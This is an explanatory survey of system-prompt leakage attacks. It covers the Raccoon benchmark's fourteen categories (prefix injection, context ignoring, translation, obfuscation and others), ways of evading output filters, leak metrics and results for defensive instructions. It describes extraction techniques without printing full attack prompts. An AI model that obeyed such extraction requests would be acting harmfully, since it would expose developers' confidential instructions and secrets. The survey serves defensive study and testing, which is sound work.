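# Types of prompt-leakage attack, and why a defence must be tested against all of them

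## System prompts, how they leak, and how a leak is measured

A system prompt is the hidden text that a developer places before the user's messages to set an application's role and rules. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have one, as do the many smaller applications that companies build on the same language models. Prompt leakage, or prompt extraction, is the disclosure of that text, or of information in it, to someone who was not supposed to see it. Usually a user causes a leak with a message that gets the model to repeat, translate or otherwise reveal the prompt. Researchers group these messages into attack categories by technique. A model may resist one category and fail against another, so a test of a defence is hard to interpret without knowing which attacks the testers used and what they counted as a leak.

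### What the hidden instructions contain

In May 2026 the Washington Post published an article by Kevin Schaul on the rules behind popular chatbots, which the German research centre RC Trust summarised in *Understanding the Secret Commands Behind AI* (2026). The Greek news site in.gr also covered the article, in *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* ("System instructions"), and reported that Ásgeir Thor Johnson, an Icelander with no stated role beyond playing with AI as a hobby, had obtained the prompts by talking the best-known chatbots into disclosing them. The prompts ranged from 2,300 to 27,000 words. Their lengths already varied widely a year earlier, when Breunig (2025), in *Claude’s System Prompt*, counted 16,739 words in a prompt that Johnson had extracted from Claude and 2,218 in the one for o4-mini, a model then available in ChatGPT.

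Most of the rules concern the chatbot's personality or keep its answers in line with company policy. According to in.gr, Claude's prompt forbids reproducing song lyrics, even a single verse, ChatGPT's bans a handful of stock phrases, and Grok's lifts restrictions on adult sexual content. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, has a rule against mentioning goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are plainly relevant. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that nobody had to extract this rule because OpenAI had posted it on GitHub with the rest of the tool's source code, in a set of base instructions of more than 3,500 words.

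A more systematic picture comes from Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, who collected 1,309 system prompts from company publications and from popular public repositories, many of which hold leaked prompts. They found seven recurring topics:

- the role the AI is to play
- its capabilities and field of expertise
- its style of communication
- safety, security and legal compliance
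- the tools and technical environment it works with
- its underlying values
- the quality of its answers

System prompts for general-purpose products and single-purpose bots cover the same topics in different proportions. Passages about the bot's role make up over 40% of the text segments in single-purpose prompts and over 25% in general-purpose ones. Over 40% of general-purpose prompts deal with tools and operation, about twice the share of single-purpose prompts that do.

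A small application's prompt may be most of the product, so anyone who obtains it through a leak can get much the same behaviour by giving it to the same model. In a larger system, the leaked prompt may describe tools and safety rules that an attacker would like to work around. Some developers also put passwords or access keys in the prompt, against the advice of security bodies.

Some companies publish their system prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that xAI regularly releases the full prompts for Grok and that Anthropic publishes prompts for Claude, though Anthropic's published versions omit the tool descriptions. It found no such disclosure for the frontier systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Researchers can compare extracted text with the published prompts.

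### Leakage, prompt injection and jailbreaking

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) starts with prompt injection, the broadest of three overlapping terms that writers use loosely. An application has an original task, which its system prompt normally states. If a user's message gets the model to carry out a different task instead, the user has injected that task. The injected task need not be harmful. In the paper's example, an assistant meant to summarise a book writes a recipe for cheesecake.

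Prompt leakage is one possible outcome of an injection. Another is goal hijacking, in which the model does the attacker's task but discloses nothing. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues define jailbreaking as the part of prompt injection that aims at harmful output, such as instructions for violence. Neumann and colleagues also apply the word to prompt leakage, describing online communities that extract prompts by "jailbreaking techniques". The text of a leaked prompt may be innocuous, so a model that reliably refuses to explain how to build a weapon may still recite its instructions if asked in the right way.

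The same weakness underlies all three. Developers expect the system prompt to outrank the user's message, but the model receives both as a single stream of text and must have learned which part has authority. Labels that mark where one ends and the other begins give only limited protection. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) attacked 11 models, some of which had such labels built in. They recovered 86% of the test prompts from GPT-4, which had the labels, averaged over three collections of prompts and allowing for small errors.

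### Why a trained refusal gives way

Companies train models to decline certain requests, and many system prompts also tell the model to keep the prompt confidential. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations of why models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes fail to do so. Applying these explanations to prompt leakage extends the paper's argument only slightly.

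They called the first one "competing objectives". Training rewards a model for continuing a text plausibly, following instructions, and refusing what it should refuse. An attacker can write a request that makes these goals conflict. The standard example is prefix injection, which tells the model to begin its answer with given words of agreement. The instruction looks harmless by itself, and a model trained to be obliging tends to follow it. Once the answer has opened with agreement, a refusal is an unlikely continuation, so the model complies.

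The other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that refusal training doesn't cover every kind of request the model understands well enough to answer. A model learns languages, file formats and encodings from an enormous body of text, but the examples that teach it to refuse are far fewer and resemble ordinary requests. Refusal training can therefore miss requests in an encoding such as Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.

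The two failures need different repairs. Teaching a model to refuse in forty more languages would narrow the gap in coverage but might not help against prefix injection, which gets the model to begin its reply agreeably. Training it to give refusal more weight against other objectives might leave unfamiliar encodings as effective as before. If Wei and colleagues are right, there is little reason to expect resistance to prefix injection to carry over to encoded requests, and somewhat more reason to expect it to carry over to other attacks that exploit the same conflict between objectives. Prompt leakage adds a complication because the refusal often rests on a line in the system prompt as well as on training, so the model has to rank two contradictory instructions.

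Neither explanation implies that a more capable model will be safer. Better instruction-following could equally help the attacker, and Zhang and colleagues found that they could tend to extract a larger share of the prompts from models that scored higher on a general knowledge test. However, the correlation was weak (0.28, where 1 would be perfect) and came from 11 models that are now several generations old.

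### What counts as a leak

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of tested system prompts that an attack recovers. This rate can depend as much on how a study defines "recovers" as on the attack.

Exact match is the strictest measure. Under it, Zhang and colleagues count a prompt as leaked if every sentence of the prompt appears word for word somewhere in the attacker's reconstruction. They check sentence by sentence because models often open with a pleasantry or number the lines, which would make a comparison of the whole text fail. Even so, a leak is counted as a failed attack if the reconstruction changes one capital letter or adds one space.

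Their second criterion uses Rouge-L recall, the share of the system prompt's words that reappear in the answer in the same order:

$$\text{Rouge-L recall} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of prompt and answer}}{\text{length of the prompt}}$$

A common subsequence is a series of words found in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. (The program may instead count tokens, the words and word fragments into which a model divides text.) Zhang and colleagues treat an extraction as successful if the longest common subsequence is at least 90% of the prompt's length. Extra text in the answer doesn't lower this percentage, because the denominator is the length of the prompt alone.

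The two criteria can rank models in opposite orders. By exact match, averaged over the three collections of test prompts, Zhang and colleagues extracted 48.7% of prompts from Alpaca-7B and 44.6% from Llama-2-chat-7B, which makes Llama look slightly safer. By the 90% criterion, the same attack queries extracted 67.9% from Alpaca and 87.0% from Llama, because Llama more often reproduced most of a prompt without copying it exactly.

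To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model has this ten-word system prompt: "You help customers choose paint and never discuss competitor prices." An attacker gets four different answers from the model.

| Answer | Words recovered in order | Rouge-L recall | Leak at the 90% cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt, verbatim | 10 | 1.0 | Yes |
| "I help customers choose paint and never discuss other prices" | 8 | 0.8 | No |
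| "Vous aidez les clients à choisir une peinture et ne parlez jamais des prix des concurrents" | 0 | 0.0 | No |
| The whole prompt in Base64 | 0 | 0.0 | No |

The second answer lacks "You" and "competitor" and falls short of the cut-off, although the attacker now knows nearly everything. A lower cut-off would catch it, but no cut-off would catch the French answer, which reveals the entire prompt without sharing a word with it. A real prompt would probably score a little above zero, since names and numbers tend to come through translation unchanged. Base64 is even harder to catch this way. The word "paint" by itself becomes "cGFpbnQ=", which anyone can decode in seconds with a free tool. A benchmark that scores raw answers by shared words will therefore report translation and encoding attacks as failures even when they succeed completely, and its attack success rates for those categories will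 depend more on the scoring method than on the model.

One remedy is to decode the answer, or translate it back into the original language, before scoring it. Decoding restores the text exactly if the model encoded it without errors, but translation does not. Even an accurate translation into French and back may well change "discuss" to "talk about", which lowers the score.

Semantic similarity compares the meanings of two texts instead of counting words. A separate model converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score, commonly the cosine of the angle between the two lists, is high when the meanings are close. If the model handles both languages, the French answer should score high, but the Base64 string probably would not unless someone decoded it first. The score can also be high when nothing private has leaked. An answer such as "I can help you pick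 a colour for your kitchen" is close in meaning to the paint prompt, but an attacker could learn as much from the shop's front page.

Some testers instead give the prompt and the answer to another language model and ask whether the answer discloses the prompt. This judge can recognise a translation or a paraphrase, and perhaps a simple encoding, but it makes mistakes, and its verdicts can change with the wording of the question. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues advise against leaving consequential decisions to a model judge alone. In their own audit, they put a random 16-character code in the system prompt and counted a leak only when the exact code appeared in a response. This check requires no judgement, and it can detect the code even in an answer written in French, because a random code has no translation. But it tests only one short secret, and whether a model reveals a code may not predict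 whether it would reveal three pages of instructions.

All these measures need the true prompt or secret for comparison, except the judge's more flexible reading, and even the judge is normally given it. An outsider attacking a commercial product doesn't have this text, and language models can invent a plausible system prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore sent many differently worded requests to the same application and looked for agreement between the answers, reasoning that invented text is more likely than real text to change from one answer to the next. They then trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the true prompt an answer contained, based on that answer and the others, and took the answer with the highest estimate as their guess. When the estimate exceeded 90%, the guess was a real leak more than nine times in ten for most of the models they reported,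 and about eight times in ten for Alpaca-7B.

If repeated attempts produce the same text, that is good evidence that an extraction like Johnson's is accurate. It is weaker evidence than a comparison with the original prompt, because a model could in principle invent the same text every time, and every answer could leave out the same passage.

### Three kinds of defence

A defensive instruction is text added to the system prompt that tells the model not to reveal the prompt. An input detector is a separate check for attacks that runs before the model answers. An output filter blocks answers that contain the system prompt.

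Defensive instructions, input detectors and output filters can each fail in a different way. In the audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, the prompt included an instruction that forbade giving out the code in prose or poetry, or through translation, riddles or games. An AI agent directed by a researcher still got the code out of 296 of the 363 models tested. An input detector has to recognise the request in any form, so one built from plainly worded English examples may miss an attack in Finnish. An output filter that looks for the prompt's own words has the same weakness as Rouge-L recall, so it would miss the French answer about paint. Zhang and colleagues exploited this weakness in commercial chatbots by asking for output in languages such as Finnish and Japanese. They chose languages that share little vocabulary with English because an English-only filter would be less likely to catch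 the leak.

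## Raccoon's fourteen categories of extraction attack

*Raccoon* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. It covers fourteen categories of prompt-leakage attack, with three attacks for each, and adds ten compound attacks that combine two categories in one message. It uses the same fixed set of attacks on every target. Most of the category names come from collections that other researchers had made for a broader purpose.

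### Five handwritten queries

The studies closest to Raccoon used no more than five attacks each. In *Prompts Should not be Seen as Secrets*, Zhang and Ippolito (2023) wrote five queries by hand and tried them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B, an open model. The secret prompts were 200 opening messages from ShareGPT, a site where people post ChatGPT conversations, and 153 role descriptions from a public list. Zhang and Ippolito counted a prompt as extracted if at least one of the five answers scored 0.6 or more on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. They extracted 81.9% of the prompts from GPT-4, 89.0% from GPT-3.5 and 73.1% from Vicuna, averaged over the two collections. With Carlini, they later expanded this work into the study of 11 models described above.

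Because only one of the five queries had to succeed, these figures don't show which kind of attack worked. Some queries just ask for the text, while others tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, supply the first words of a compliant answer, or include an invented refusal followed by a second request. Raccoon has separate categories for most of these techniques.

Zhang and Ippolito tested two kinds of request against an output filter. The filter returned an empty answer whenever the model's text shared five consecutive words with the prompt, and the success rate of the original queries fell to zero on every model. They then changed the queries to ask for a special symbol between the words, or for the text in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With the filter still running, the modified queries extracted 86.6% of the prompts from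 GPT-4, slightly more than the original queries had extracted without it. The filter therefore gave GPT-4 no real protection against disguised requests. The figure for Vicuna was only 29.7%, which Zhang and Ippolito attributed to its weaker ability to follow instructions about disguising its output.

### A competition and a game

Two much larger collections of attacks appeared in 2023, though neither was mainly about recovering whole system prompts. For *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) ran an online competition with $37,500 in prizes, in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts. In each of the ten challenges, a model had a task such as translation, and contestants had to make it print a set phrase or a hidden key instead. *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on and through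 prompts, identifies the second challenge as the one about leakage, but even there the target was a short key. Several teams obtained it by typing only the label that would normally precede it, presumably because the key was then the most likely continuation.

The competition's rules also influenced which attacks people submitted. Contestants scored more for shorter prompts and twice as much for beating ChatGPT, which tended to add unwanted text after the required phrase. One team solved this with context overflow, which fills so much of the model's limited space for text that only a few words of answer fit. This helps an attacker who needs an exact five-token phrase but would be useless for extracting a prompt of several pages.

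Schulhoff and colleagues compiled a list of 29 techniques from the submissions and earlier papers. In their list, a technique can be a kind of another, as typos are a kind of obfuscation, or a part of another, as a simple instruction is usually part of a special case attack. To see how common each technique was, they had GPT-4 sort 1,000 prompts from the competition. Its labels agreed with their own about 75% of the time, so the techniques are hard to tell apart consistently even with written definitions.

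The other collection came from an online game about a bank. In *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), players defended their accounts with instructions telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to say "access granted" only to someone who entered a secret access code. Other players attacked these accounts without seeing the code or the instructions. They could hijack the model, making it grant access without the code, or extract enough of the instructions to learn the code and enter it. Players made 126,808 attacks, 69,906 of them distinct.

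Toyer and colleagues turned part of this material into a benchmark for extraction. They first selected 2,326 attacks that had made the model print the exact access code or had let the attacker enter the correct code straight afterwards. They paired these at random with defences from the game and kept a pair only if the attack extracted the code from at least two of three reference models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant 1.2 and PaLM 2). After removing unsuitable pairs by hand, they had 569 samples. An answer counts as a leak if it contains the access code, so an attack can succeed without recovering the rest of the prompt.

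Toyer and colleagues also built a benchmark for hijacking in much the same way, so we can check whether resistance to extraction predicts resistance to hijacking. The table shows the six models that they did not use to select the attacks.

| Model | Hijacking attacks resisted | Extraction attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.3% | 69.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 66.1% | 44.9% |
| Claude 2.0 | 53.1% | 50.9% |
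| Llama-2-70B-chat | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 49.4% | 30.0% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 41.1% | 33.3% |

GPT-4 was the most resistant to both hijacking and extraction, and Toyer and colleagues suggest that the same properties may help a model resist both. Among the lower-ranked models, resistance to one attack is a poor predictor of resistance to the other. Llama-2-70B-chat was more resistant than CodeLlama to hijacking but much less resistant to extraction. Toyer and colleagues noticed that the Llama chat models often gave wordy refusals that accidentally disclosed part of their instructions, which hurts them against extraction but not hijacking. Llama-2-7B-chat's second-best score against hijacking is also less impressive than it looks, because the model refused so often that it accepted the correct access code less than a fifth of the time.

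### From 29 techniques to fourteen categories

Wang and colleagues based their classification on both collections, but thirteen of their fourteen category names also appear in HackAPrompt's list. The exception, context manipulation, merges context injection, context continuation and separators, which they thought were too specific as separate categories. In HackAPrompt, context continuation adds the attacker's instruction to the end of the developer's instruction as if it were part of the same sentence. Separators are rows of dashes or blank lines that make the developer's instruction look finished. Although these two attacks work differently, the merger is reasonable because both change what the model treats as its current instructions.

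Wang and colleagues also removed types that they considered irrelevant to extraction, such as style injection, which asks for an answer in a style that makes refusal unlikely. If the user forbids long words, for instance, the model can't easily produce the formal refusal it learned in training. It's not obvious why this is irrelevant to prompt leakage, since Raccoon keeps refusal suppression, which works in much the same way by banning words common in refusals. One possible reason is that a ban on long words would also change the wording of the leaked prompt, and Raccoon measures leaks by Rouge-L recall, which needs the original words.

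Raccoon's list leaves out the relations between techniques. HackAPrompt classes translation as a kind of obfuscation, and payload splitting and fill in the blank as kinds of task deflection, in which the attacker disguises one task as another. Raccoon puts all of them on the same level as prefix injection. A defence that fails against both obfuscation and translation has therefore failed in two of Raccoon's fourteen categories, but arguably in only one of HackAPrompt's areas.

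### Writing the 42 attacks

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 sort 569 extraction samples from the game Tensor Trust into categories and found that most fell into a few. They also considered the game's task, obtaining an access code, much simpler than recovering a full prompt. They therefore adapted some of the samples and wrote new attacks for the categories the samples did not cover.

Two authors independently wrote at least five examples for each category. They then discussed the examples and kept the three that best represented the category, rejecting badly worded ones and near-duplicates. They also removed attacks that didn't work in preliminary experiments. The final set had 42 attacks, three in each of the fourteen categories.

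Unlike using the game's attacks as they were, this procedure gives a rare technique the same weight as a popular one. In a collection dominated by a few techniques, a model could achieve a good average by resisting only those. The drawback is that each category has only three messages, all from the same small group of writers. Wang and colleagues take the success rate of the most successful message as the category's rate, which gives a fairer idea of what a determined attacker could do than an average would. Even so, a low rate for translation means only that those three messages failed, and another language or wording might have worked.

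### What each category does

The descriptions below follow Raccoon's definitions, with HackAPrompt's explanations where these make the mechanism clearer.

| Category | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Cognitive hacking | Gives the model a role or an imaginary situation without restrictions, in which disclosing the prompt seems normal |
| Context ignoring | Tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions, including any about secrecy, and then asks for the prompt |
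| Context manipulation | Makes the system prompt look finished, or the request look like part of it, so that the model takes the request as its current task |
| Defined dictionary | Hides the request in a Python dictionary, a piece of code that pairs each phrase with an output, and asks the model to look up the output and act on it |
| Distractor instructions | Surrounds the request with irrelevant or misleading instructions to confuse the model |
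| Few-shot prompt | Shows invented examples of the prompt being disclosed, so that the model continues the pattern |
| Fill in the blank | Leaves a gap for the model to complete, usually at the start of the system prompt |
| Instruction repetition | Makes the same request several times in one message |
| Obfuscation | Encodes the request, or asks for the prompt in code, to avoid detection |
| Payload splitting | Cuts the request into fragments and asks the model to join them and carry out the result |
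| Prefix injection | Tells the model to begin its answer with given words of agreement, which make a refusal an unlikely continuation |
| Refusal suppression | Forbids the words that a refusal would normally contain |
| Special case | Invents an exception to the rules, such as a secret phrase that permits disclosure, and then invokes it |
| Translation | Makes the request in a language other than English, or asks for the prompt in another language |

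### Grouping the categories by cause

This reference groups the categories by the weakness they exploit, applying Wei and colleagues' two explanations, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, to Raccoon's definitions. Wang and colleagues do not group them this way.

Ten categories seem to depend mainly on competing objectives: cognitive hacking, context ignoring, context manipulation, distractor instructions, few-shot prompt, fill in the blank, instruction repetition, prefix injection, refusal suppression and special case. In a typical attack, the request is in plain English and refusal training should cover it, but the rest of the message gives the model a competing reason to comply. Prefix injection, few-shot prompts and fill in the blank use the model's tendency to continue a text plausibly. Refusal suppression and special case use its tendency to follow instructions, by adding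 a rule that it can obey only by not refusing.

Context manipulation fits less well. A heading or a row of dashes exploits the model's difficulty in telling where the developer's text ends and the user's begins, but gives the model little reason to comply. The category belongs here only if the developer's and attacker's instructions count as the competing objectives. Instruction repetition is a doubtful fit too, since repeating a request adds emphasis but no new argument.

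The other four categories (defined dictionary, obfuscation, payload splitting and translation) seem to depend mainly on mismatched generalisation. The model can read the code, join the fragments or understand the language, but it learned to refuse from examples that probably looked different. Defined dictionary is the least certain case, because the request inside the dictionary is usually in plain English. Schulhoff and colleagues also note that such attacks contain few-shot examples, so part of the effect may come from the pattern of phrases and outputs.

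On this grouping, resistance to prefix injection should carry over to refusal suppression more reliably than to translation. However, attacks in the smaller group require some skill from the model. A model that can't join six fragments will appear to resist payload splitting, even though nobody has trained it to refuse. Wang and colleagues found that defined dictionary and payload splitting worked only on GPT-4-1106, the most capable model they tested, and they attribute this to its better ability to follow instructions. A weaker model's low score in these categories is therefore poor evidence that its defences work.

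### Prefixes, languages and formats

Prefix injection has its own category in Raccoon, but players of Tensor Trust used a broader version of the technique. Toyer and colleagues used a program to group 3,912 successful attacks by vocabulary and arrived at sixteen strategies. One of these, "response prefix", accounted for 221 attacks. Players using it usually told the model to begin with its standard rejection and then print the prompt. These attacks succeeded even though the answer opened like a refusal, so controlling the answer's structure may have helped the attacker more than making it sound agreeable. An input detector that looks only for dictated words of agreement would miss this version.

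Raccoon calls multilingual attacks "translation". The category includes both requests written in another language, such as Spanish, for the prompt in its original English and requests written in English for the prompt in Spanish. An input detector is more likely to miss the first kind, and an output filter the second, so a developer can't tell from a single success rate for translation which defence needs work.

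Raccoon has no separate category for formatting requests. Its obfuscation category covers requests for the prompt in an encoding such as ASCII decimal, which replaces each character with a number. Like the translation category, it includes both disguised requests and disguised answers. Its definition doesn't mention structured file formats such as JSON or YAML, which programmers use to store data. People can still read text in these formats, so asking for the prompt as a JSON file isn't obfuscation in the ordinary sense. A model could do well in all fourteen categories and still reveal its prompt when asked for it in one of these formats.

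### Overlap between the categories

Wang and colleagues' example of obfuscation also uses prefix injection, although the definitions suggest that each attack uses one technique. The example asks in plain English for the prompt and then dictates the start of the answer, which agrees to the request and says that the prompt follows in ASCII decimal. The attacker specifies the encoding only in this prefix, so removing the prefix would also remove the formatting request. If the attack succeeds, a tester cannot tell whether the encoding or the prefix was responsible.

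Several other examples in the paper's appendix combine techniques in a similar way:

| Category of the example | Other techniques in the same message |
|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | Dictates opening words of agreement, as in prefix injection, and imitates the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, a form of context manipulation |
| Few-shot prompt | Invents a command that permits administrators to see the prompt, as in special case, and begins each invented answer with the same cooperative phrase |
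| Distractor instructions | Tells the model to abandon its task, much as in context ignoring, and dictates the first word of the answer |
| Defined dictionary | Tells the model to switch to a different task before introducing the dictionary |

The distractor example dictates the first word of the answer, a piece of internet slang unrelated to the request. The word doesn't express agreement, so the message falls outside the usual definition of prefix injection, but it still controls how the answer begins. Prefix injection and distractor instructions share this feature, which may be one reason both were effective across all the models that Wang and colleagues tested without a defence.

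The overlap makes it harder to tell from Raccoon whether success against one kind of attack predicts success against another. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse whenever a message dictates the opening of the answer. Its score for prefix injection should improve, and so may its scores for obfuscation and fill in the blank. The developer might conclude that the training had generalised to encodings, when the attacks in all three categories contained the same sentence. To separate the effects, a tester would need to send the obfuscation attack with and without the dictated opening and compare the results.

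Raccoon's appendix allows one clean comparison. An example labelled "plain", which belongs to none of the fourteen categories, asks the model to repeat its previous instructions. The example for instruction repetition is the same sentence written three times, so any difference between their results must come from the repetition. Wang and colleagues seem to have counted the plain request as a fifteenth category in some of their results. For single attacks without a defence, the shares of categories that worked against each model include 0.87 and 0.73. These match 13 and 11 out of 15, but no number of categories out of 14 gives either figure.

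### The ten compound attacks

Real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to one technique at a time, and the collections suggest that few do. Toyer and colleagues report that the game's attacks often combined several strategies, which players had copied from successful attacks on their own accounts. Schulhoff and colleagues found that almost all the injections in their data contained at least two instructions. Raccoon calls an attack "compound" only if it combines two of Raccoon's own categories, but most of its "singular" attacks also contain two instructions. A prefix injection, for example, contains a request for the prompt and an instruction about how to begin the reply.

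Wang and colleagues chose five categories for the compounds, mostly on the basis of how well each had worked alone against GPT-4-1106. Prefix injection, distractor instructions and special case were the three most effective. Context manipulation came from the middle of the ranking. Payload splitting was the least effective category except on GPT-4. Five categories make ten possible pairs, and Wang and colleagues wrote one attack for each:

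| Combination | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Two of the three strongest categories | 3 |
| One of the strongest with context manipulation | 3 |
| One of the strongest with payload splitting | 3 |
| Context manipulation with payload splitting | 1 |

Raccoon sets out to compare pairs of strong techniques with pairs that combine a strong technique and a moderate or weak one. A second technique might overcome a defence that stops the first, but it also makes the message longer and harder to follow, and a model that loses track of the instructions won't disclose anything.

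Wang and colleagues combined the attacks by hand, and how they did so depended on the techniques. Context manipulation is easy to add, because a line announcing a new section can go in front of almost any request. Payload splitting changes the whole message. When combined with prefix injection, it splits both the request and the dictated opening of the answer into fragments that the model must join. Special case can make the other technique conditional, so that, for example, the model must begin with the dictated words only if the user has entered a secret phrase.

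Some of these pairs contain more than two techniques. The attack that combines special case with distractor instructions also dictates an opening that promises the entire system prompt, which is prefix injection, though it isn't labelled as such. The attack that combines context manipulation with distractor instructions describes how the prompt begins and what its last part is about, a hint similar to fill in the blank. Comparing pairs with and without prefix injection will therefore understate the effect of a dictated opening, because at least one of the pairs labelled as not using prefix injection also dictates an opening.

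The choice of categories also limits the compounds. Four of the five belong to the larger group above, which seems to depend on competing objectives, and only payload splitting belongs to the smaller one. If the two weaknesses are separate, messages that exploit both should be especially hard to defend against, but Raccoon tests such combinations only through payload splitting, which most of the models could not follow even by itself. None of the ten official compounds includes translation or obfuscation. The obfuscation example comes closest to testing prefix injection with an encoding, but Wang and colleagues classify it as a single attack.

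## What Raccoon's tests found, and why prefix injection did best

Wang and colleagues ran Raccoon's attacks on seven models from 2023 and early 2024, first without a defence and then with a defensive instruction in the system prompt. Every model leaked badly without a defence, and prefix injection was among the most effective attacks in both conditions. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the scores below are weak evidence of how easily a current chatbot leaks, but they show how differently one model can respond to different kinds of attack.

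### Seven models and 197 custom GPTs

The test prompts came from custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. Wang and colleagues gathered more than 48,000 of these from websites that list them, picked 200 at random and obtained the instructions of 197 by hand. The other three had expired links or were duplicates. Custom GPTs don't normally display their instructions, so the researchers presumably had to extract them, which would mean that every working GPT in the sample leaked its prompt.

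Raccoon then tested the prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4-1106 (1106 is the version's date, 6 November 2023), Google's Gemini-Pro and two open models, Llama-2-70b-chat and Mixtral-8x7B. It set every model to choose the most likely next token each time, which makes the results repeatable but misses leaks that would appear only if an attacker sent the same message several times.

Raccoon counted an attack as successful if its Rouge-L recall was above 0.8. This is more lenient than the 90% cut-off in the study by Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, but an answer that reveals three quarters of a prompt still counts as a failed attack.

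For the defended tests, Wang and colleagues used 14 templates, ready-made defensive instructions that a developer can paste into any system prompt. They found the templates on Twitter, on GitHub and in the 197 test prompts themselves, so some of those prompts must already have contained a defensive instruction. Unless Wang and colleagues removed these instructions, the undefended results slightly understate how easily an unprotected prompt leaked.

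### Three summary scores

For each model, Wang and colleagues calculated every attack's success rate (ASR) on the 197 prompts, then summarised the rates in three ways. Below, $A$ is the set of all attacks, $C$ is the set of categories, and $A_c$ is the set of attacks in category $c$.

$$\text{Best single attack} = \max_{a \in A} \text{ASR}(a)$$

$$\text{Category average} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \max_{a \in A_c} \text{ASR}(a)$$

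$$\text{Share of working categories} = \frac{\left|\{c \in C : \max_{a \in A_c} \text{ASR}(a) > 0.5\}\right|}{|C|}$$

The best single attack score applies to an attacker who already knows what works on the model. The category average is the mean success rate of the most successful message from each category. The share of working categories is the proportion of categories with a message that succeeds more than half the time.

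Without a defence, the seven models scored as follows:

| Model | Best single attack | Category average | Share of working categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5-0613 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5-0125 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-1106 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

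The most successful single attack on each model had similar results. All the models had at least one serious weakness, and the worst was on GPT-4-1106, where a prefix injection recovered 99% of the prompts. The models differed far more in the share of attack categories that worked on them, which ranged from 0.07 to 0.87.

Wang and colleagues also report that models which follow instructions better, as measured by the AlpacaEval 2.0 test, tended to leak more. The table supports this only in part. GPT-4-1106 was the most capable model and had the highest score for a single attack, but both open models had higher category averages. Seven models, three of them versions of GPT-3.5, are also too few to confirm the trend.

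Test results can go out of date quickly. Across three versions of GPT-3.5, the category average fell from 0.44 in June 2023 to 0.32 in November, then rose to 0.38 in January 2024. A developer who tested an application on the November version and let OpenAI update the model would have had a somewhat leakier application two months later, even with the same prompt.

### One weak point among fifteen

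GPT-3.5-1106 looks like the safest of the undefended models, with scores of 0.84, 0.32 and 0.07. The 0.07 means only one attack category worked more than half the time.

The share of 0.07 probably means one category out of fifteen. Wang and colleagues seem to have counted the plain request as an extra category, and all seven shares in the table match multiples of one fifteenth. The example would hardly change if there were fourteen categories, because one fourteenth also rounds to 0.07.

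The best attack on GPT-3.5-1106 recovered 84% of the prompts. From the category average, we can work out how well the best attacks in the other fourteen categories did:

$$\frac{15 \times 0.32 - 0.84}{14} \approx 0.28$$

A tester who tried one of the 15 categories at random would have missed the most effective one 14 times out of 15. The tester would typically have seen about 28% of the prompts leak and might have concluded that the model kept most prompts safe, when a different message would have extracted 84% of them. Even a test of five random categories would have missed the most effective one two times out of three.

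A narrow test would have been much less misleading on Llama-2-70b-chat, where 13 of the 15 attack categories worked, so almost any one would have exposed the problem. Testing only one kind of attack is therefore riskiest on models that resist most attacks, and a careful developer is likely to choose those models.

Wang and colleagues describe prefix injection and distractor instructions as effective on all the models, but the result for GPT-3.5-1106 qualifies this. Only one category of attack worked more than half the time on that model, so at least one of these two must have worked half the time or less.

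### What the defensive instructions changed

Adding a defence helped some models much more than others. GPT-4-1106's score for the best single attack fell from 0.99 to 0.03, while Llama-2-70b-chat's fell only from 0.95 to 0.90. The table gives the scores with a defence for single-category attacks and for the ten compound attacks.

| Model | Best single-category attack | Best compound attack | Average, single categories | Average, compounds |
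|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5-0613 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5-0125 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5-1106 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Adding a defence moved GPT-4-1106 from the highest score for a single attack to the lowest, so its undefended result was a very poor predictor of its defended one. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained its November 2023 models more heavily to obey safety instructions. If so, a model that follows instructions well will obey an attacker when the developer has given it no reason to refuse, but will obey the developer when their instructions conflict.

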